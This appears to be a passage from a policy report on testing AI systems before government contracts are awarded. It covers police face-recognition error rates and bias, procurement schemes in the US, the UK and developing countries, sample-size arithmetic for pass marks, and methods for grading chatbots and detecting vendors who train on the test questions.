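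The force's public explanations also need more care. It tells residents on its website that the likelihood of a false alert is "less than 0.2%", which it equates to fewer than one in 57,000 faces. One in 57,000 is about 0.002%, so the percentage makes false alerts sound about a hundred times more likely than NPL found. The same page gives the number of faces scanned before the pause as more than 108,000, while the assessment gives it as about 2.6 million.

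Big Brother Watch said that Essex appeared to have taken the company's claims at face value and deployed a system it had not tested. That was nearly true in 2024, though the force did run a two-day acceptance test that July, with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and recorded no false positives at a threshold of 45. It later confirmed that by 16 January 2025, after five months of scanning crowds, it had neither carried out nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. Essex deserves credit for then helping to commission two independent studies, stopping its use of the system when one of them produced poor results, and publishing both. If it had done the same work before signing, it would have known the error rates while it could still choose another supplier.

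### Cognitec and the Police National Database

Police across Britain had searched the Police National Database with Cognitec's software for years before the National Physical Laboratory published its test results in 2025. At one setting, the false positive identification rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

At these rates, if officers ran 1,000 searches in each group for people with no photograph in the database, the software would return at least one wrong person in 55 searches for Black people, 40 for Asian people and fewer than one for white people. These differences are much larger than those NPL found in Corsight's live system. The consequences can also be more serious, because a false lead from a database can send detectives to someone's home in another part of the country, while a false alert in the street usually ends after a short conversation.

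The usual safeguard is that an officer compares the faces before acting on a match, but software that searches millions of photographs is good at finding people who look alike. Wilding and Booth describe a case in which retrospective search mistook one man of south Asian heritage for another. Officers then arrested him over a burglary that took place 100 miles from his home, in a city where he had never been. Policing Insight defends the technology on the grounds that people make far more mistakes at such tasks than good algorithms do. That supports using good software, but it is also a reason not to rely on officers to catch its errors.

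Police leaders responded to the bias by raising the match threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces objected that they were losing leads, and police leaders reversed the change.

The objection has some force. Of every 1,000 searches, 420 that used to produce a possible match now produced none, and some of those would have led to an offender. But others would have produced only innocent lookalikes, so the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many correct leads the police had lost. To weigh the change, the police would have needed to test each threshold on old cases in which they knew who the offender was, and count how often that person appeared on the list. They could also have counted the wrong names at each threshold, separately for each ethnic group.

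The harm from returning to the old setting fell mostly on Black and Asian people, who had no part in the decision. A limit on false positives for each group, written into the contract or into published rules, could still have been changed, but only openly and with reasons given. The ICO said in March 2026 that it was still discussing the bias and its wider implications with the Home Office.

### IDEMIA and the Home Office's comparative test

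The Home Office scored bidders' algorithms in its own test environment before choosing one for the new national service. IDEMIA, the French company that also supplies the EU's border matching system, won the competition. NPL then tested the winning algorithm separately.

Such a test removes the problem Essex had. Every algorithm processes the same images on the buyer's equipment, so no vendor can pick the most flattering result from an old American test or quote a differential that nobody else calculates. The buyer can also compare the products, which isn't possible from NPL's report on one company's software alone.

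How well a comparative test protects the public depends on how it is scored. India's National Crime Records Bureau also planned to run bidders' software on its own photographs, but its scoring counted only searches for people in the database, so bidders lost no marks for false matches. Scoring for a British police database would need to count both correct and false matches for each ethnic group, because an overall average could hide a gap like Cognitec's.

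The separate NPL test matters because the Home Office had an interest in the result, having paid for the competition and needing to replace software with an embarrassing record. In December 2025 it said that NPL had found no statistically significant bias in the new algorithm, and that operational testing would follow early in 2026. The Corsight results are a reason to ask what threshold, database size and number of false matches that finding rests on. The outside evidence is encouraging, since IDEMIA also had the best ratio in the NIST figures that Computer Weekly checked, but its false match rate in those figures was highest for older West African women, as Corsight's was.

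Even with a better algorithm, the police still have to choose a threshold. If a strict threshold again returns few names, forces will have the same reason to object as they had with Cognitec's software. NPL's finding will apply only if they keep to the settings NPL tested. The Home Office could publish the chosen threshold with the error rates for each group, and commit to publishing any change.

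Police use of face recognition is growing quickly. The government has pledged £26 million for the national system, according to Policing Insight, and plans to increase its live recognition vans from 10 to 50. It also plans a national centre, Police.AI, to build, test and assure AI for the police. If the centre tests products before forces buy them and publishes the results, a force like Kent would no longer have to copy its evidence from a neighbouring force's supplier.

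## Testing AI systems before the contract is awarded

The Home Office ran every bidder's face-matching algorithm on the same images before it chose one. Essex Police learned its system's error rates after signing the contract. Since 2025, officials and researchers have proposed several ways to make testing a normal part of buying AI. The proposals differ in who runs the test, whose data they use and who pays, and few of them would prevent a vendor from winning the contract because of a bad result.

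### The instruction to US federal agencies

Most US federal agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" when they evaluate proposals for AI systems. This requirement comes from OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which applies to tenders from 30 September 2025 onwards and to later renewals of older contracts. Agencies should also consider building a test environment on their own networks. During earlier market research, they should seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use.

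The stricter rules apply to the contract, not the choice of winner. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself, which should resemble real data and be hidden from the vendor. An agency could therefore choose a winner after a demonstration on the vendor's own examples and test the system on its hidden data only after signing. Even then, it may let the vendor run the tests if it watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to check.

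OMB sets no pass mark and does not require agencies to reject a product that tests badly. It protects agencies' right to share test results internally but doesn't ask them to publish any. The memorandum also exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. The phrase "to the greatest extent practicable" lets an agency skip testing for a trivial purchase, but an agency in a hurry can also use it to skip testing.

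Federal agencies can get some help with testing from USAi, a GSA platform where staff can try leading models before they decide what to buy. In March 2026 NIST announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would help the GSA develop evaluation methods for the platform. CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and run hands-on tests, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. USAi offers general tools such as chat, code generation and document summaries, so it would help an agency choose a chatbot but not fraud-detection software.

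### Advice to American states

Fewer rules bind state governments. Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida for *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a Federation of American Scientists memo. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. In a larger set of state AI contracts, the average length was seven years.

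Kim and Kesari's main example is MiDAS, the fraud detection system that Michigan's unemployment agency bought in 2013 for $47 million. In two years it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. They put its false-positive rate at 93%, which apparently means the share of its accusations that were wrong. If that is right, a small test on old claims before the launch would have exposed the problem, because caseworkers checking 50 of its accusations would have found about 46 of them wrong.

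One proposal calls for standard contract clauses, a review that depends on risk, and vendor fact sheets as a condition of both award and renewal. The review is modeled on San José's, where the city's Digital Privacy Office approves low-risk requests without delay. For a high-risk system, the office carries out an impact assessment and asks the vendor for a fact sheet. Security and privacy staff then review the material before the system is tested. The proposal also calls for short contracts, under the rule "no test, no renewal".

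The memo does not propose running bidders' products side by side or specify who would supply the test data. A vendor could win the contract based on its fact sheet and face a serious test only at renewal. None of the 39 fact sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues read earned full marks on performance, so they would be a poor basis for the initial award.

### A plan for poorer countries

Governments in low- and middle-income countries spend about $5.4 trillion a year on procurement, and AI vendors and nonprofits are sending them large numbers of offers. In August 2026 the Center for Global Development, a Washington research group, set out its plans to help these governments in *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. The plan distinguishes three situations, in which a government buys a finished product, hires a vendor to build one, or tries to attract companies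 into a market where no product exists.

This matters for testing because a government can compare bidders' products only if they already exist. If it is hiring a vendor to build something, it has to judge the vendor's ability instead, and past turnover is a weak measure of that. For empty markets, the Center suggests a "common task framework", in which every company attempts the same real task and is scored the same way, possibly for a prize. It also asks whether contracts tied to a benchmark would let a government switch supplier when a better model appears, or whether benchmarks change too fast for that.

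These are research questions so far. The Center for Global Development plans to consult experts for a year and to try out its recommendations with governments and development banks. It hasn't decided who would run the tests or pay for them.

### The Pentagon's call for a test system

M-25-22 leaves out the intelligence agencies and much military AI. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave companies less than two weeks to propose a test system for both. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) describes the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT.

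The US Department of War (DOW) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) want a "harness" for testing AI and a method for writing benchmarks that fit particular missions. The harness is software that connects to any vendor's AI, gives it tasks, scores the answers and reports the results, including on networks with no outside connection. According to Jamison (2026), in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the benchmarks must break a capability into measurable tasks, define the scoring, and use openly available models to set a fair baseline. Such a baseline can help any buyer judge whether a product is worth its price. If a free model gets 88% of the tasks right and a bidder's product gets 89%, the buyer has reason to question paying for the product.

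The harness must also compare humans alone, AI alone and the two together, and it must give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors" (quoted in Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). The second condition will be hard to meet if the company that builds the harness also sells AI, or has partners that do. The government could reduce the risk of bias by writing the test questions itself and keeping them from the builder. The announcement does not commit any programme to reject a product that scores badly.

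### Britain's paid trials

The British government pays companies to develop and try out AI before deciding whether to buy it widely. On 31 August 2026 it opened the first four competitions of a scheme worth up to £100 million (UK government, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). They cover health service productivity, defence, computing efficiency and the safety of AI agents. Officials had consulted companies on the scheme's design that spring, with replies due by 16 May (UK government, *Request for Information Sovereign AI R&D Procurement*).

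Contracts run from £250,000 to £10 million, and most should be worth £1–3 million, according to *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) by Sovereign AI, the government unit in charge. The budget would cover about 50 contracts at £2 million each. Only small and medium-sized firms registered in the UK can apply, and they keep the intellectual property. The unit sets no minimum turnover or cash reserve and may pay some of the money in advance.

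Sovereign AI staff, the departments involved and independent technical experts judge the applications against published criteria. The companies then "develop, test and demonstrate" their products with public-sector users, so vendors do much of the testing themselves. Sovereign AI also invests in British AI start-ups, so it could have a financial interest in a company it is judging, though the independent experts are a partial safeguard against this.

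A trial doesn't oblige the government to buy the product, but it could give the company a head start in a later competition, as Palantir's pandemic work for the NHS did. The department could avoid this by keeping its test cases and running rivals' products on them too.

| Scheme | Who tests | Whose data | Who pays | Effect on the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's M-25-22 | The agency; after award, possibly the vendor | The agency's own after award; open before it | Open | Agencies must test where practicable, with no pass mark |
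| Kim and Kesari's advice | State staff, in outline | Open | The state, largely with existing staff | Fact sheet needed for award, test for renewal |
| Center for Global Development's plan | Undecided | A shared benchmark, as one option | Undecided | Undecided |
| MYSTIC DEPOT | Government, on a system that a vendor builds | Government-defined benchmarks | Government | Open |
| Sovereign AI's scheme | The company, with public-sector users | Depends on the project | Government | No promise of a later purchase |

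### A test for the welfare department

A buyer can do more than any of these schemes requires. Suppose the invented welfare department has five bidders for its fraud software. The department first defines the task and the most harmful errors. The software will pick claims for a caseworker to investigate, and payments stop during an investigation. A missed fraud costs the department money, while a wrong flag may leave an honest household unable to pay its rent. As in the EU contract example, the software may flag no more than 1% of honest claims and must catch at least 60% of frauds.

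Next the department builds a hidden test set. It draws 5,000 claims at random from the past two years and has investigators examine each one, because a test built from old fraud files would favour software that repeats caseworkers' suspicions. If 5% are fraudulent, the set contains 250 fraudulent claims and 4,750 honest ones. An official who has no dealings with the bidders keeps the test set. The department also gives bidders 200 similar claims to practise on, so that none of them fails because its software misreads a date format.

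The tender has to state the pass marks, the scoring and what happens to a bidder that fails. If it states only that the department "may take test results into account", officials who like a product can easily ignore a bad result. The tender should also bar bidders from writing the criteria or editing the report, as Evolv did with its scanner test.

All five products then process the same 5,000 claims on the department's computers. Each bidder must use the practice claims to commit to a software version and threshold beforehand. Otherwise a vendor could adjust the threshold until its results looked good. Any bidder that misses a pass mark is eliminated, and the department scores the others on quality and price.

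Afterwards, the department publishes the method, the number of claims and every bidder's error rates, removing the losing bidders' names if necessary. It records the exact version of the winning system and keeps some unused claims to test later updates.

### How many cases a test needs

If a product makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the buyer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. This follows because a product with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of making no mistakes in *n* trials, and setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. An error-free run of 50 trials therefore shows only that the rate is below about 6%, and the buyer needs about 300 error-free trials to show that it is below about 1%.

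An Indian police tender shows the problem with setting an accuracy requirement without doing this calculation. Biometric Update's *Biometrics tenders issued in India for railway station security, govt employee management* reports, citing MediaNama, that a tender document for Bengaluru's railway stations required face recognition with error rates below one in a million. The police would need about three million error-free trials to confirm this. The software was supposed to scan 100 faces a second, so it could process three million in less than nine hours. But someone would also have to establish each person's true identity, which would take one person more than four years of full-time work at ten seconds a face.

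It is much easier to show that a product fails the requirement than that it meets it. If the true error rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing an error in 1,000 trials would be about 0.1%, so a single error would be strong evidence that the product had failed. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, Corsight's software missed about one in ten of the people it was looking for. A force would have to reject every bidder if it applied the Bengaluru figure to misses, and would have no accuracy standard if it didn't.

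The press reports leave unclear which errors the police meant. If they meant false matches per comparison of two faces, testers could make three million comparisons by checking 2,000 people against 1,500 photographs of other people. This test would be easy to run, though the comparisons are not independent because each face appears in many of them. But a limit per comparison would protect the public less than it seems to, because with a watchlist of 2,000, each passer-by would have a 0.2% chance of a false match. At 100 faces a second, the system could produce one false alert every five seconds.

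The same Biometric Update article describes a more sensible demand. The India Trade Promotion Organisation, which had about 600 employees, wanted attendance devices that were at least 99.9% accurate. Checking that takes 3,000 error-free trials, which the staff could complete in five days by each signing in once a day. Repeated trials with the same people are somewhat less informative than trials with new people, but the organisation could at least run the test.

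Three hundred trials is the smallest test that can confirm a 1% limit, but it allows no errors, so it rejects many good products. Software with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow some errors. A product exactly at the 1% limit would wrongly flag about 47 of the welfare department's 4,750 honest claims. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the department should pass only products that flag 35 or fewer. A product with a true rate of 0.5% would nearly always pass.

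The department can be more lenient about missed frauds and pass a product that catches 150 of the 250, although a product whose true catch rate is slightly under 60% might then pass too. The department has to decide whether the vendor or the households should bear the risk of an uncertain result, and it can reasonably decide differently for each kind of error.

Ranking two good products takes more cases than ruling out a bad one. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time and another 97%. The usual formula for the number of cases each system needs is

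*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03] ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,500

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The formula assumes that each system gets its own cases. Fewer are needed when both systems process the same set, as in the department's test, and tend to fail on the same difficult cases. If the weaker system also fails on two-thirds of the cases the better one gets wrong, about 800 cases are enough.

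A buyer doesn't need that much certainty to make an award, because it has to choose somebody. If each system were tested on only 300 cases, the worse one would come out ahead roughly one time in ten, which is less often than if the buyer compared brochures. Certainty matters more for the pass mark, because a mistake there harms the public, and the risk of a mistake grows with the number of bidders. If ten products all had true error rates right at the limit, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. The department can guard against this by testing the winner on a second hidden set of cases before it signs the contract.

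### Cost and delay

This kind of testing is expensive. If an investigator spends an hour on each of the 5,000 claims, the department needs about three years of one person's work. Investigators can do most of it while officials are still drafting the tender, so it need not add much delay. But the median state AI contract is worth about $1 million, according to Kim and Kesari, and few agencies would spend a fifth of that on a test.

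They reply that review should depend on risk and that states can share the expense. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in the larger set came through one cooperative programme, in which a lead state negotiates terms that other states can adopt. If the lead state also ran the test, dozens of governments would get the results for the cost of one test. Each could then add a few hundred of its own claims to the test, because software that works in Utah may make errors in states where people live or shop differently.

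Health researchers have a related idea, the platform trial, which tests several treatments within one standing study and adds new ones as they appear. This avoids setting up a new trial each time. McDonnell (2026) argues in *Learning at the Speed of AI* that platform trials could make the evaluation of medical AI faster and cheaper, but acknowledges open problems with funding, governance and regulators' acceptance.

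Speed is a harder problem in defence. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that proper testing typically takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for four contracts with developers of large AI models. The Pentagon had also cut its operational testing office in half. A standing harness like the one in MYSTIC DEPOT would shorten each test, but the Pentagon would still need staff to write the tasks and study the failures.

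The cost of testing also has to be weighed against the cost of a bad purchase. Checking 50 of the fraud accusations made by Michigan's MiDAS system would have taken a caseworker a week or two. The state paid a $20 million settlement over MiDAS and then replaced it with a system projected to cost $78 million over ten years.

### Small vendors and legal challenges

Preparing for a test costs money, which is harder on a firm with ten engineers than on a multinational. Yet small firms may lose more under other selection methods. Indian start-ups, for example, objected to the turnover, past-project and NIST requirements in the face recognition tender. A buyer that runs the test on its own equipment and charges nothing can drop most of those conditions. It can also screen all bidders on 300 cases first, invite only the best to the full test, and pay those firms a fixed fee to help cover their costs.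 Sovereign AI's advance payments serve the same purpose.

Losing bidders may go to court over a test, arguing, for instance, that the cases favoured a rival. This is more likely if the buyer makes arithmetic mistakes like the one in the Indian tender's scoring formula. But losing bidders can also challenge an award based on brochures, and the buyer then has less evidence to defend its decision. The buyer can help protect itself by letting bidders comment on the method before bids are due, identifying products by number instead of name during testing, and giving an outside auditor a sealed copy of the test set before any bidder's software is run on it. A judge could then inspect the set in private, and the buyer could keep using it.

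### Private data and vendors who train for the test

The best test data are often the most sensitive. Benefit files contain details of claimants' illnesses, debts and family quarrels, and the claimants never agreed to have them used to choose software. If the software can run on the department's own computers, the vendor does not need to see the files, which is one advantage of the test environments that OMB asks agencies to consider. The department can also remove names and addresses, unless the software needs them.

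Many AI products run only on the vendor's servers, so testing them sends the vendor every question. A contract can forbid the vendor from keeping the questions, but the buyer would find a breach hard to detect. The buyer should therefore assume that those questions are no longer secret and write new ones for the next round. Sometimes the law prevents the use of real data, as with some of the EU's police and border databases. Paid volunteers can supply test data instead, as they did for NPL's face recognition tests. Artificial records are easier to make, but they leave out the oddities that cause real errors.

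Vendors will also prepare for the test. This helps the department if, for example, a company improves its software's handling of benefit claims because it knows they will be tested. Preparation is a problem when the software has learned the particular test questions. The main defence is to keep the questions secret, as the GSA does with its benchmarks. The Pentagon's call also requires its benchmark method to provide "gaming resistance".

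A buyer can look for signs that a vendor has seen the test questions by writing a few hundred new ones every year and comparing each product's scores on the new and old sets. If a product gets 96% of the old questions right and 85% of the new ones, the vendor may well have seen the old set. The new questions might instead be harder, so the buyer should run an older model with a fixed version on both sets as a control.

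### Products that change after the award

A test applies to one version of a product. A contract can set conditions for new versions, in addition to the notice and comparison periods in the GSA's clause. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, and to return to the previous one if the new version fails. A vendor can do so only if it still has the previous version, which a reseller of another company's model may not. A reseller's contract should instead let the buyer suspend the product or end the contract.

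The reserve of unused claims makes it easy to retest the winning product. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest claims before the award, it should flag about five in a fresh set of 1,000 honest claims. If an update has tripled the rate, it will flag about 15, and the department would notice the difference without statistical analysis.

Short contracts make it easier for buyers to act on such results. Open Contracting Partnership (2026) recommends a short first term with renewals that depend on performance, and a right to terminate at 60 to 90 days' notice, instead of a fixed five-year term. Vendors will probably charge more for a short commitment because they have less time to recover their setup costs. The department could limit the increase by promising renewal to any vendor that keeps passing the same test.

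### Chatbots with no single right answer

A chatbot that explains benefit rules is harder to test than fraud software, because it can give many acceptable answers to one question, while investigators can eventually establish whether fraud software was right about a claim. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 proposal *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* identifies open-ended uses as an area where the Pentagon in particular lacks standard safety benchmarks.

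Buyers can still test a chatbot by scoring parts of each answer. The department could take 300 questions that claimants have asked its telephone helpline. For each question, staff list the facts a good answer must contain and the mistakes that would fail it. A good answer about appeals, for example, gives the right deadline and the name of the form, and an answer with the wrong deadline fails even if the rest is polite. Staff separately count answers that admit uncertainty and give the helpline's number, because these are unhelpful but harmless. Two caseworkers mark each answer without knowing which company's product wrote it, and a third settles disagreements.

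The sample-size rule still applies to serious mistakes. A chatbot that makes none in 300 questions probably has a serious-error rate below 1%. If it answers 2,000 questions a month, it could still give up to 20 claimants a wrong deadline or amount each month. Asking 30 questions ten times each provides weaker evidence than asking 300 different questions, although some repetition is useful because a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days.

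Grading is less exact than counting false matches. If the two caseworkers disagree on ten answers in a hundred, a two-point gap between bidders is weak evidence of which product is better. The department can rule out the products with several serious mistakes and choose among the rest on price, or ask staff to compare pairs of answers and count how often they prefer each product's.

A written test also can't show how claimants will use a chatbot over a long conversation, or whether it leaves them better off. A 2025 guide from research groups on evaluating such tools separates the questions of whether a tool works as intended, whether people use it, and whether it improves outcomes. Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduces case studies of groups that have tried to answer them. A pre-award test mainly addresses the first question. For the other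 two, the department could run the best two chatbots in separate offices for three months, under the same written error limits, and count how many claimants in each office miss a deadline.
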